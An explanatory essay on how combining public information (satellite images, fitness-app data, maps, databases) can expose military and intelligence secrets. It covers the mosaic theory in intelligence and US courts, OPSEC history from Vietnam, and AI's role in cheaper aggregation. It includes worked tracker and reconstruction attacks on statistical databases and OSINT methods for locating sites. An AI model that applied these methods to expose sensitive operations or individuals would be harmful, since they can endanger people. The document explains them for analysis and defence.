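# AI aggregation of public signals and the erosion of operational secrecy

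## How public facts can reveal a secret

The mosaic theory is the claim that individually harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when combined. Intelligence officers learn it as a working rule, and since the 1970s governments have also used it in court to justify withholding documents. For most of that time, combining the information took trained people many hours. Operational secrecy means keeping others from knowing what an organisation is doing or about to do. Artificial intelligence makes this harder, even when no classified documents leak, because it can now do much of the work of combining public information.

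In February 2022, students at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California used publicly available data to detect the start of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. One student noticed a Russian military unit in a commercial radar image. Its vehicles stood in formation just off a highway, with no sign of a camp going up. Another student found a TikTok video of the same unit on the road. The next day, a third opened Google Maps and saw a traffic jam at that spot, near the Russian city of Belgorod, at about three in the morning local time. The jam crept towards the border. About an hour later, Vladimir Putin announced a "special military operation". White (2022), in *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war*, recalls that the students were nervous about concluding that the invasion had begun.

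Anyone could have looked at all of this. Jeffrey Lewis, the students' senior colleague, explained in VICE's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine* that the jam would have meant little without the satellite images from the days before, which showed the group what was on that road.

The jam was a signal, an observable fact that is more likely if a particular secret is true than if it is false. Putting the image, the video and the map side by side was aggregation. Concluding that the war had started was inference, because none of the three showed this directly. Aggregation can happen without inference, since a database may hold every piece for years before anyone draws the conclusion.

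Professionals call this kind of work open-source intelligence, or OSINT. The US intelligence community defines it as "intelligence derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information", according to *Responding to OSINT*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Defenders practice operations security, or OPSEC, which means finding and controlling the unclassified signs that would give an operation away. *OPSEC Indicators*, a text of US military doctrine, describes an adversary who keeps a profile of normal activity and studies whatever departs from it. A sign that recurs with an operation enters the profile even if the adversary doesn't know its purpose. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.3*, which revised a 2012 edition, added social media, geotagging and data mining to the list of weaknesses.

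Few people dispute the mosaic theory as a statement of fact. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) locates the controversy in the theory's use as an argument for withholding records or silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak.

### Four kinds of secret

An operation usually has several secrets. An outsider may want to know whether it exists, where it is, when it will happen, or how it works and what its owners intend. Public facts can expose one of these without exposing the rest.

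The existence of a large facility such as a factory is hard to hide because it needs a roof, deliveries and staff. Vivdych (2026), in *Shadows, roofs, job ads give Ukrainian arms plants away to Russian analysts*, reports a warning from Ukrainian experts about such traces. The roof and its shadow are physical traces, while job advertisements are written ones that a plant in need of welders will have trouble avoiding. A plan that five people discuss in a room may leave neither kind of trace.

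A military deployment can be public while its exact location stays secret. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France's aircraft carrier, the Charles de Gaulle, was going to the eastern Mediterranean. The newspaper Le Monde then found a sailor's run on Strava, an app on which people publish their exercise routes. The route looped through open sea northwest of Cyprus. According to Gizmodo's *Strava's Fitness App Exposed the Real-Time Location of a French Aircraft Carrier*, a satellite image from about an hour later showed the ship roughly six kilometres from the run. A ship's position is out of date within hours, but details of a base's layout stay useful for longer because the base doesn't move. Vandermeersch (2026), in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, found detailed and potentially sensitive information about American bases in the Middle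 East on public mapping platforms.

Changes in public data, including gaps, can also reveal the timing of an operation. France keeps its ballistic-missile submarines at Île Longue, near Brest, where guards collected phones but overlooked smartwatches. NDTV's *Strava Fitness App Leads To Massive Security Breach On French Nuclear Submarines*, which relays Le Monde's findings, describes an officer who logged 16 runs along the docks in early 2023. His activity stopped on 3 February and resumed on 25 March, and two colleagues' accounts had the same gap. An injury could explain one runner's absence, but three people who stop and start on the same days were probably somewhere together, and at a submarine base the likely explanation is a patrol.

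In March 2025, the French armed forces ministry answered a deputy's question about the Strava leak, in a reply recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Strava*. The ministry held that the press's data allowed at most an estimate of a submarine's sailing date after the event. A submarine leaving Brest might be on a technical trial, an exercise or a patrol, and the data revealed neither the nature of the voyage nor its route. The ministry had reason to play the matter down, but it was right to separate the date from the purpose and the route. It was less convincing on prediction, because enough past sailing dates could reveal a pattern that helps predict later ones. *French submarine crew accidentally leak sensitive information through Strava app* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) lists patrol schedules among the things the crews gave away.

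Intent leaves the fewest physical traces. A ship looks the same on an exercise as on a patrol, and troops massing at a border look much the same whether their government means to invade or to frighten. An observer has to infer intent from what people say, or from preparations that would be wasteful if the intent were different. Some intentions produce no preparations. In *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of CIA forecasting in the 1970s, Schweitzer restricts the Bayesian method to activities that give preliminary signs, and says it would be hopeless for predicting which military leaders will be in Cairo on a particular day. The inner workings of things such as weapons and software are similarly hard to see from outside.

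### How weak signals add up

The arithmetic behind the mosaic is Bayes' rule, which takes its simplest form in odds. An analyst starts with prior odds that the secret is true. Each new signal has a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the signal is if the secret is true than if it is false. Then

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

and the revised odds become the prior odds for the next signal. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, who took part in the CIA's tests of the method, gives the example of foreign troops deploying to a border. If an analyst thinks the deployment twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double.

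Most real signals are weaker. Schweitzer analyzes an Israeli finance minister's remark that the economy was in a state of war and scarcity. An analyst judged the remark 99% likely if Israel was planning to attack Syria within 30 days and 80% likely if it was not, a ratio of about 1.24. That raised the probability of an attack only from 10% to 12%. Eleven independent remarks of the same weight would raise it from 10% to more than 50%.

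Suppose a watcher thinks there is a 2% chance that an operation starts this week, which is odds of 1 to 49. Five signals then arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, weak enough that a sensible person would dismiss any one of them. Multiplying the five ratios gives 243, which raises the odds to 243 to 49, or about 5 to 1. With each signal, the probability rises from 2% to 6%, 16%, 36%, 62% and finally 83%. No single signal is nearly sufficient, so an official who reviewed them one at a time could in good faith approve all five for release.

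That calculation weighs each signal separately, whereas the mosaic theory often holds that signals reveal more in combination. David Pozen's 2005 law-review abstract, in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, describes the finished mosaic as "worth more than the sum of its parts". This happens when one item changes what another means. A traffic jam at 3 a.m. somewhere in Russia has a likelihood ratio for war close to 1, since roadworks and crashes cause jams too. The ratio is much larger if the jam is on the stretch of road where an armoured column was waiting the day before. Such pairs damage secrecy more than any list of separately harmless facts would suggest.

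Dependence between signals can also work the other way, and this is where mosaics most often mislead. Suppose the five signals are a full car park, cancelled leave, booked-out hotels, extra fuel deliveries and a busy runway. An operation would produce all five, but so would an exercise. Multiplying by 3 for each signal is valid only if, when there is no operation, seeing one signal does not make the others more likely. Here it does, because an exercise would produce them together. If the five signals are only as strong as two independent ones, the multiplier is 9 instead of 243, and the probability is about 16%.

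Dependence between sources can severely reduce the information they provide. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be "remarkably low". In the textbook case, n equally accurate sources, with the same correlation ρ between the errors of every pair, carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. With a correlation of 0.375, five sources are equivalent to two independent ones, and no number of sources is equivalent to more than 2.7. The watcher in the example would therefore get no further than about 28%, however many more signals came in.

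Zlotnick gives the example of a large power that has threatened a small neighbour for months and now moves troops to the border. The only believable alternative to invasion at that point is extreme pressure short of it, which would also involve moving troops. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1 and the odds of invasion hardly change, although in hindsight the movement looks like strong evidence. To partly correct for redundant evidence, analysts in Schweitzer's group at the CIA rated only one of two items they thought overlapped.

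Watching many sites at once also makes real warnings harder to pick out. Suppose a system checks 1,000 quiet sites each day and raises a false alarm at 1% of them. That is about ten false alerts a day, or about 3,650 a year. If one additional site really is preparing something and the system always detects it, the watcher gets about eleven alerts that day, and each has about a 9% chance of being right. Even a good detector produces mostly false alerts when real preparations are this rare.

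A second check with the same error rate would cut the ten false alerts to one every ten rounds, provided the two checks' errors are independent. The Middlebury students did something similar by looking at a road they already had reason to suspect instead of searching the map of Russia for odd traffic.

The CIA's trials never settled how well formally weighing evidence predicts surprises. Schweitzer reports that the calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than analysts' intuition did, and no hostilities followed. But Zlotnick observes that the status quo is usually the right answer in intelligence forecasting, so correctly predicting quiet months doesn't show that the method can also predict hostilities.

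### Inference, leaks, theft and purchase

Stories about an adversary who "found out from open sources" often conflate several ways of learning a secret. In a leak, someone with access passes it on. In a theft, an outsider breaks in or intercepts it. In a purchase, the adversary buys private data, such as credit records, from a company. In an inference, the adversary works out the secret from public data, so restricting access to the secret itself does not prevent its discovery.

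Information about the American bases that Iran attacked in 2026 came from both public and non-public sources. Vandermeersch's maps were public, but the pictures of the damage that serving soldiers gave CBS News were a leak. Militarnyi's *Iran Used Social Media Data and Russian Satellite Imagery* (2026) describes Iran studying routines at the bases through social media, fitness apps and mapping services, together with satellite imagery that Russia had probably supplied. Because an ally's imagery is not public, the episode is good evidence that Iran collected public data but much weaker evidence that public data would have been enough.

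Timing misleads in the same way. Vivdych recounts that in 2022 a pro-Russian Telegram channel posted the location of a tank workshop in Kyiv, and Russian missiles hit it two days later. The channel's operators may have worked out the location from photographs or heard it from a neighbour, and the missile crews may have had the coordinates before the post appeared.

Some cases are borderline. The sailor on the carrier published a run, and a newspaper used it to work out the warship's position. That is inference, though from a careless disclosure. Purchased data is harder to classify, because the American definition of OSINT includes whatever is commercially available, however private the people in the data may think it. Fredman (2025), in *The ‘Mosaic’ Method and the Value of CIA Names to U.S. Adversaries*, draws on 36 years in American intelligence and freely mixes different ways of getting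 information. His example of a mosaic combines university enrolment data, flight records, conference attendance lists and commercial credit information to pick out people whom a foreign service might recruit. He adds that CIA officers booking a flight assume Russian intelligence can see the reservation. Because a real adversary uses everything it has, the contribution of public information has to be estimated from cases or experiments that used nothing else.

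### The work that AI can make cheaper

Judging the evidence always took more work than multiplying likelihood ratios. In Zlotnick's tests, a machine already stored the odds and did the arithmetic, while analysts judged each item. Schweitzer compares the analyst to the neck of a funnel whose top grows wider every year. His group needed a day to evaluate a batch of items, and its reports were at least three days old when readers got them.

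The effort lay in five kinds of work, all of which the Middlebury students did by hand. Finding the evidence took hours of scrolling through TikTok, and a tip. Reading it involved getting facts out of a radar image or a video in a foreign language. Arms Control Wonk's *Open-source intelligence*, a collection of working guides, includes methods for measuring a building by its shadow and for extracting the time and camera type from a photograph's metadata. The students also had to recognise that this unit, unlike the others, was not making camp, and link the evidence by showing that the image, the video and the red line on the map all concerned the same vehicles. Finally, they had to weigh whether the evidence was strong enough to announce publicly that a war had begun.

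Software can do some or all of the finding, reading, linking and weighing, and since 2023 researchers have been measuring how well language models do it. Faster finding and reading bring in items that nobody would have paid a person to look at. Faster linking matters most for facts that are dangerous only in pairs, because 10,000 items make about 50 million pairs, too many for any office to check. Speed helps least with weighing. A fast search may return forty pages that all repeat one report or one deliberate fabrication, and a system that counts them as forty signals will assign near-certainty to a claim that has only one source.

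## From the 1960s to the 2000s: secrecy in war, in court and in databases

A military staff can also add up weak signals to find out what its own side is giving away. American forces first did this systematically in Vietnam. By the summer of 1966, their bombing was doing less damage than planners had expected. Ground troops who searched areas hit by B-52 bombers also found lighter enemy losses than expected. Either American intelligence had the enemy's location wrong, or the enemy knew the bombers were coming.

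### Purple Dragon

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, found the first evidence that forces in North Vietnam had warning of American air raids. An NSA account reprinted by the blog Station HYPO describes an unusual Morse character in some messages on a radio network supporting Chinese forces there. Analysts remembered the character as a mark of urgency. On a hunch, they compared the marked messages with American air raids and found one for almost every raid on the north-east of the country. The messages stopped when the United States paused its bombing over the new year of 1966. In *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a partly declassified NSA history, the briefer who told General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalls that Wheeler slammed a fist on the desk and shouted that they had been penetrated.

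The investigators doubted that spies or broken codes could explain the problem, because they assumed that North Vietnam could not read the best American ciphers and did not have enough agents to learn of every operation in advance. This left the Americans themselves as the likely source. From December 1966 to April 1967, Pacific Command teams working under the cover name Purple Dragon followed air operations from planning to completion. At each step they asked what an enemy could notice, paying most attention to details that seemed too small to matter.

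Air-traffic notices were one source of advance warning of B-52 strikes. International aviation rules require crews crossing between control centres' zones to file a flight plan and reserve an altitude. The receiving centre then broadcasts a notice to airmen with the route and times. Hours before a strike, centres in Manila and Saigon were passing on the time the bombers would reach their refuelling point. An earlier study on Guam had found two more signs: weather aircraft flew out twenty hours before a launch, and supply staff discussed it over open radio in the last hour. The Air Force could not simply classify the notices, because they exist to prevent collisions, so it cut the detail in them and sent them later.

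Reconnaissance drones had a different weakness. Before every mission, the base at Bien Hoa sent an encrypted message to Da Nang. The Purple Dragon team predicted 18 of 24 missions from the pattern of traffic on that link alone, because encryption hid what the messages said but not when they were sent. Within a week, the Pacific Command had a secure teletype link running that transmitted a constant stream of characters, whether or not it was carrying a message. The share of drones that came back rose from 35% to 70%.

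The fighter-bomber raids on the north were the hardest to protect. Commanders sent the orders for each raid to 120 organisations, and the tanker aircraft used the same refuelling points throughout the war. But enemy radar could detect the raiders soon after take-off anyway. The team considered changing the tankers' radio procedures but decided against it because the change would have complicated refuelling without shortening the enemy's warning by much.

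Warnings of B-52 strikes appeared to fall sharply. In December 1966 North Vietnamese stations broadcast alerts before 34% of strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. By April 1967 they did so before 5%, with less than half an hour's warning. These figures cover only the two stations that the National Security Agency had identified, so they would miss warnings sent another way. The agency's historian found that in most cases the enemy, after losing one source, searched until it found another, so the gains seldom lasted.

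In 1969, American infantry near Saigon captured most of a radio-intercept unit and some 2,000 documents, which made it clearer what information the enemy had been using. Earlier estimates had put no more than 300 people on this work inside South Vietnam, but the new evidence pointed to at least 4,000. Their best source was ordinary conversation over unencrypted military radio. A captured North Vietnamese lieutenant colonel listed other signs of a coming ground operation, such as supply movements, extra patrols and the arrival of certain reconnaissance aircraft. He could also predict the next operation from the time since the last, because the Americans spaced them so evenly.

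Vietnam is therefore strong evidence that routine, unclassified habits can forewarn an enemy, but weaker evidence that public information can. The notices to airmen were public, but the enemy also had spies and intercepted military radio, which takes thousands of trained listeners.

### The five-step process

In January 1988 President Ronald Reagan made the Purple Dragon method a requirement across the national security departments. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Directive Number 298* divides it into five steps, which the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *The National OPSEC Program* (1990) explains one by one. Applied to a B-52 strike, they would run like this:

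1. Identify the critical information, meaning the few facts that would ruin the operation if an adversary had them. For a strike these are the target and the time.
2. Analyse the threats. Planners work out who wants those facts and what each adversary can actually collect at that time and place, such as radio traffic or flight notices.
3. Analyse the vulnerabilities by going through the operation in order, as an outsider would see it. This includes supply, maintenance and budgeting, where signs are usually easiest to get at. The weather flight turns up here.
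4. Assess the risk. Planners weigh the harm from losing the information, and the chance that an adversary will collect and use it, against the cost of preventing that.
5. Apply countermeasures, which may mean changing a procedure, hiding something or deceiving the observer. Where nothing affordable works, the manager either accepts a less effective operation or cancels it.

Whoever is responsible for the mission chooses the countermeasures, because secrecy reduces effectiveness and someone has to balance the two. The cycle then starts again, which fits the experience in Vietnam, where closing one leak was followed by finding another.

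The second step proved important. After the war, staffs surveyed exercises in which there was no real enemy with known interests, and the teams recorded every possible lapse without asking whether anybody could exploit it or would care to. Such a list gave commanders no way to choose which lapses to address. The NSA ran the government's operations security training for years, until an unpublished White House memorandum from Donald Trump's first term moved leadership of the programme to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center. Federal News Network's *Agencies are on the hook to increase 'operations security' training, education* reports that officials there also worry about unclassified material outside the military, such as early regulatory decisions that somebody could use to manipulate markets.

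### The argument in court

Military staffs treated the mosaic as a reason to change their own habits. Government lawyers treated it as a reason to withhold information from other people, and from 1972 judges largely accepted it. (Securities law has a mosaic doctrine too, but that one protects investors who combine public facts.)

The first important case concerned Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement and was planning a magazine article and a book about the agency. The government asked for an order requiring him to submit his writing for review before publication. In United States v. Marchetti (1972), a federal appeals court upheld such an order but confined it to classified information that was not already public. It also declined to let judges second-guess whether the CIA had classified an item correctly. The court reasoned that an item that looks trivial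 to an outsider may matter a great deal to somebody who knows the context, and that judges do not know enough about foreign intelligence to tell. The CIA first demanded 339 deletions from the book and eventually insisted on 168. The publisher left blank spaces in place of the deleted passages.

The mosaic theory got its name in the courts from Halkin v. Helms (1978). Opponents of the Vietnam War sued officials, including the former CIA director Richard Helms, for intercepting their international messages without warrants. Congressional inquiries had already described the interception programmes in public, but the government refused to confirm or deny whether it had acquired any particular plaintiff's messages. The appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, comparing modern intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic". It reasoned that a list of whose messages the NSA had and had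 not picked up could show a foreign government which communication channels the agency was monitoring. In this case, at least, one can follow the inference from the list to the secret. But the ruling left the plaintiffs unable to prove that their messages had been intercepted, which was the central fact of their case.

Courts then applied the theory to disputes under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. In Halperin v. CIA (1980), the same court let the agency withhold details of its payments to private lawyers, and likened a piece of intelligence to a piece of a jigsaw puzzle. The Supreme Court followed in CIA v. Sims (1985), where two requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions behind MKULTRA, a CIA programme of the 1950s and 1960s that included secret drug experiments on people. A statute required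 the CIA's director to protect "intelligence sources", and a lower court had read this to cover only people whose information the agency could not have got without promising confidentiality. The Supreme Court rejected that limit and held that anyone who supplies information the agency needs for its work can be a source. It also let the director withhold the institutions' names, because an observer might use them to identify the researchers.

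Four years later the Court applied much the same reasoning to protect a private person. In Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (1989), journalists asked for the FBI's summary of the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Any arrests or convictions would already have been on public record somewhere, but the Court held that releasing the summary would invade Medico's privacy without justification. Records scattered among courthouses and police stations have a "practical obscurity" because finding them all takes so much work, and compiling them in a single computerised file removes that obscurity. A year later the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff observed that computers were also removing the protection that distance and time had once given many signs of military activity.

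After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government pressed the theory harder. It closed the deportation hearings of people it linked to the investigation, arguing that terrorist groups could piece together the investigation's progress from what the hearings revealed. In Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft (2002), one appeals court ruled the blanket closure unconstitutional, partly because the same argument could have justified closing almost any hearing. Another appeals court upheld the policy within weeks. In 2003, a third let the Justice Department withhold the names of hundreds of detainees, reasoning that a full list might show al-Qaeda which of its members investigators had found.

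Defendants have since used the theory against the government. emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion* traces the line about what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" from Sims to United States v. Maynard (2010), in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. Anyone could have watched each trip, but the court held that a month of trips reveals far more than any single trip and that collecting them amounts to a search. When the case reached the Supreme Court, opinions by Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of this view, according to Just Security.

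### Classification by compilation

Presidents wrote the same idea into the rules on classified documents. Reagan's order of 1982 let officials classify information whose release could do damage "in the context of other information", with no requirement to name that context. President Bill Clinton's order of 1995 set a narrower test for compilations, and President Barack Obama kept it in section 1.7(e) of Executive Order 13526, signed in December 2009. Officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals an additional association or relationship that

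- meets the order's ordinary standards for classification, and
- does not already appear in the individual items.

Suppose one unclassified list gives the dates of cargo flights to an airfield, and another gives the flights that carried a particular engineering unit's equipment. Together, the lists show when that unit is deploying. If that fact itself qualifies as secret, officials may classify the combined list and leave the originals unclassified. They may not classify a collection merely because it is large or convenient.

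The order was still in force in 2025, but it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. An official can classify the joined list in a government computer. If both originals are public, however, a student can make the same list at home, and nobody has the power to classify the student's copy.

### How far judges should trust the claim

David Pozen wrote the first detailed study of the theory, in the Yale Law Journal in 2005, while still a law student. He called the theory "essentially valid" in his abstract, which Resource Connection (2005) reproduces. But he objected that agencies applied it in ways that nobody could falsify, that fit poorly with the text and purpose of the Freedom of Information Act, and that invited abuse. He wanted judges to scrutinise such claims more closely, and acknowledged that precedent was against him.

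A mosaic claim can become unfalsifiable. An agency tells a judge that a document would help an adversary who already holds certain other pieces of information. It does not say which pieces, either because they are secret or because it does not know what the adversary has, so the judge cannot test the claim. The same argument would cover a canteen menu, since the quantities on order show roughly how many people work in the building. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* presents Pozen's view that such a theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse.

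Jaffer objects to the theory as a legal argument for a different reason, which is that nearly every document could contribute to a mosaic. This doesn't establish that a particular document would contribute much, or that the harm outweighs the public's interest in reading it. In terms of Bayes' rule, an agency shows very little by showing that the likelihood ratio is above 1. It needs to show that the ratio is large, or becomes large when the document is combined with information the adversary probably has.

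The case for deference is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. A judge sees one request at a time, like the official who reviews five weak signals separately and approves all five, and so can miss what the documents reveal together. The agency may be unable to prove the danger in open court without revealing the missing pieces. A court can also correct a wrongful withholding by ordering the document's release later, but it cannot undo a wrongful release.

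Judges do not have to take the claim on trust. Congress amended the Act in 1974, over President Gerald Ford's veto, so that judges would decide national security cases afresh and could inspect the documents in private. A judge could use that power to ask an agency what secret is at risk, what the other pieces are and how someone could work out the secret from them. The government could have answered those questions in Halkin. An agency that cannot answer them even in private probably has no mosaic in mind. Officials also have their own reasons to withhold too much, since doing so is less likely to end their careers than releasing too much.

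In practice, judges seldom overrule agencies in freedom-of-information cases. Paul Verkuil, in *An Outcomes Analysis of Scope of Review Standards* (2002), found that federal trial courts in the 1990s reversed the government in only about 10% of these cases. They ruled against the agency in about half of disability-benefit cases, where the law requires judges to defer. Selection may explain some of the gap, because agencies can release documents before a judgment they expect to lose. The 10% figure also covers every kind of exemption. Even so, such a low rate is hard to reconcile with a statute that requires judges to decide the matter afresh.

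The Supreme Court moved further towards deference to the government in United States v. Zubaydah (2022). A prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret site in Poland. Journalists and a European court had already reported that the site was there. The Court held that the government could still block the testimony, because confirmation by insiders would do harm that press reports had not. The distinction is sound as a matter of evidence, since an insider's confirmation is a much stronger signal than a newspaper report. But the ruling also allows the government to treat a fact as a state secret in American courts even when it is known around the world.

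The FBI's own use of the theory has long been disputed. In 1982 its director, William Webster, published an article about a test called Operation Mosaic, which examined how requesters could combine innocuous releases to expose informants and investigations. The researcher Ryan Shapiro later requested the records of that test. The Bureau's preliminary search listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive, but it then told him that none met his request. In December 2019 an appeals court found that the FBI had not properly explained why files had stopped being relevant, or how it knew that others no longer existed, and sent the case back (FindLaw, *Ryan Noah Shapiro, Appellant v. United States Department of Justice, Appellee*). The court did not rule on whether the mosaic theory is sound.

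A separate case in 2017 dealt with the slips on which the FBI records such searches. Lawfare reported that Judge Randolph Moss ruled that the Bureau may withhold them case by case where a savvy requester could build a mosaic from them. One slip discloses little, but somebody who asked about fifty people and then requested all fifty slips might see which of those people the FBI had files on. Such a person is using the Freedom of Information Act to query a database, and AI has since made the letters easy to write. Computer scientists had been studying attacks of this form since the 1970s.

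### The same problem in databases

A statistical database answers questions about groups while keeping individual records private. A census office may publish the average income of a district, for instance, but not one household's income. The obvious safeguard is to refuse questions about very small groups. Here is a company of ten people whose database gives totals only for groups of two to eight:

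| Employee | Sex | Department | Salary (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | Engineering | 91 |
| 2 | F | Legal | 62 |
| 3 | F | Legal | 70 |
| 4 | F | Finance | 58 |
| 5 | F | Finance | 66 |
| 6 | M | Engineering | 80 |
| 7 | M | Engineering | 75 |
| 8 | M | Engineering | 84 |
| 9 | M | Legal | 68 |
| 10 | M | Finance | 61 |

A snoop knows that the company has only one woman engineer and wants to find out her salary. The system doesn't give a total for "women in engineering" because that group has only one member. So the snoop asks for the total paid to all women, which is 347, and then for the total paid to women outside engineering, which is 256. Both groups are large enough for the system to answer, and the difference between the totals, 91, is her salary.

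The second group, women outside engineering, is called a tracker. Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979) that a snoop need not even design a new one for each victim. If the system refuses groups smaller than k or larger than n − k, where n is the number of records, then any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members will serve against everybody. For a target C too small to ask about directly,

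total(C) = total(C or T) + total(C or not T) − total(everyone).

With k = 2 and T as "women", the first total is 347. The second, which covers all the men plus the woman engineer, is 459. The snoop adds the totals for women and for men to get the whole payroll, 715. The woman engineer's salary is then 347 + 459 − 715, which is again 91. Raising the minimum group size would eventually stop this, but the database would then refuse so many questions that it would lose most of its use.

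The operator could instead keep a log and refuse any question whose answer, together with earlier answers, would expose someone. But refusals can also reveal information. Suppose a snoop learns that the highest salary among Ann, Bob and Carol is 90, then asks for the highest between Ann and Bob. If that figure is below 90, answering would reveal that Carol earns 90, so the system refuses, and a snoop who knows the rule can work out Carol's salary from the refusal.

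Another defence is to make every answer slightly wrong. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003), by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, works out how wrong the answers have to be. In its model, each of n people has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an attacker may ask how many 1s there are in any group. The system answers with an error of at most E. An attacker who asks about every possible group can then look for a list of bits that fits all the answers to within E. Any such list is wrong about at most 4E people. To see why, take the group of people whom the list marks 1 but whose true bit is 0. The true count for that group is zero, so the system's answer was at most E, and the list's count can be at most E above that. The group therefore has at most 2E members. The same argument limits the opposite mistake to 2E people. With 10,000 people and errors of up to 250, the attacker gets at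 least 9,000 of them right.

Asking about every possible group in a database of 10,000 people is impossible, since there are 2^10,000 of them. But Dinur and Nissim also gave an attack that needs only a standard optimisation method and somewhat more than n random questions, where n is the number of people in the database. It recovers almost the whole database whenever the errors in the answers are much smaller than the square root of n, which is 100 for 10,000 people. A system that answers that many questions with errors that small reveals nearly everything, even if each answer looks harmless.

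The US Census Bureau later tried to reconstruct individual records from its published 2010 tables. It produced a record for every resident, and 46% matched a real person's record exactly. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper countered that many such matches would occur by chance, because guessing a common age and sex for a city block is often right. Their objection to the 46% figure has merit, but it does not affect the mathematics behind reconstruction.

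Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, turns the problem round by fixing a limit on leakage first. A randomised system M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S].

Differential privacy caps the likelihood ratio. Any answer the system gives can be at most e^ε times more probable with a person's record in the database than without it. For a count, the operator can achieve this by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 the noise averages 10, which barely changes a count of 5,000 but hides a count of 3.

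The limits on separate answers add up, so k answers at level ε leak at most kε in total. (Sharper theorems give a limit that grows more slowly but allow a small chance of a larger leak.) At ε = 0.1, one answer has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.11. Ten answers together have at most 2.7, and fifty have at most 148. A snoop who began with a 2% suspicion that somebody was in the database could reach about 5% after ten answers and 75% after fifty. To limit this, the operator sets a maximum total leak in advance, known as the privacy budget, and stops answering once it is reached.

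All of this depends on a single gatekeeper who holds the data, sees every question and can blur or refuse the answers. If two offices hold records on the same people and each keeps to a limit of 2.7, together they can still allow a ratio of up to 7.4. Public data has thousands of such offices. In Vietnam, the control centre in Manila, the weather crews and the supply staff all released signals of the same strike, and nobody was adding them up until Purple Dragon. Most publishers of public facts add no noise, keep no log of who has combined what, and cannot take back what others have already copied.

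Differential privacy hides whether any one person is in a dataset but deliberately preserves facts about large groups, because statisticians need them. Military secrets are often facts about large groups, so differential privacy might not protect them even when it works perfectly. For example, a count of the mobile phones at a remote airfield, with random noise added, could protect every owner's privacy and still show that two thousand people are living on a supposedly empty base.

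## 2003 to 2022: Maps, fitness apps and commercial satellites expose military sites

In 2003, American officials wanted to classify a map made by Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University in Virginia, but found they had no power to do so. Gorman had used only public material from the internet to map the country's industries and the fibre-optic cables connecting them. Blumenfeld (2003), in *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat*, reported that he could click on a bank in Manhattan and see whose lines ran into it. He used formulas to identify the links whose loss would do the most damage.

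Most of the danger came from combining the maps. When Gorman and a colleague, Laurie Schintler, clicked on one cable into a Manhattan office, the names of 25 telecommunications providers came up. A bank might pay two of those providers so that one could back up the other, without knowing that a single digger could cut off both. Neither provider's own map would show this. The closest thing to a confirmation of the findings is the reaction of that day's audience, a group of technology chiefs from large financial companies. They were "amazed" and "concerned" at how far their systems depended on one another, and suggested that the researchers not leave the building with the laptop.

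Richard Clarke, who had recently stepped down as White House cyberterrorism chief, thought Gorman should collect a grade and then burn the dissertation. Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out in WNYC's *PhDisaster* that the government could seize privately produced information only if it concerned nuclear weapons. Under softer pressure, the university put the project in a locked room and let Gorman publish only its most general findings. A Homeland Security official who wanted the details withheld was also helping the research centre look for federal money. Rappaport writes in *On the Map* that Gorman put the sensitive material in a separate report and later founded a mapping company with the department as a main client.

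Anyone could still repeat the work. Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015) mapped the country's long-distance cables in *InterTubes*, starting with the routes that some providers publish. Where a provider published only the end points, they assumed that the cable followed the nearest road or railway, then looked for public records to check. One web search about the route from Los Angeles to San Francisco turned up an official filing that named five companies sharing it. The map shows 273 cities and 542 cable conduits. The Department of Homeland Security distributed it, and Barford said in Smithsonian magazine's *This is the First Detailed Public Map of the U.S. Internet Infrastructure* that the aim was to improve security by improving knowledge. The department's position may have changed less than this suggests, because the map leaves out the cables within cities and the businesses that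 depend on them.

### The photographs from Natanz

Gorman had to assemble his map from scattered pages, but Iran's government released 48 revealing photographs at once, all from President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's tour of the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz on 8 April 2008. Outsiders had already seen the plant from above. Satellite images in the Institute for Science and International Security's *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* show a road running down to underground halls, through an entrance apparently shaped to keep out bombs, but they could not show the machines inside.

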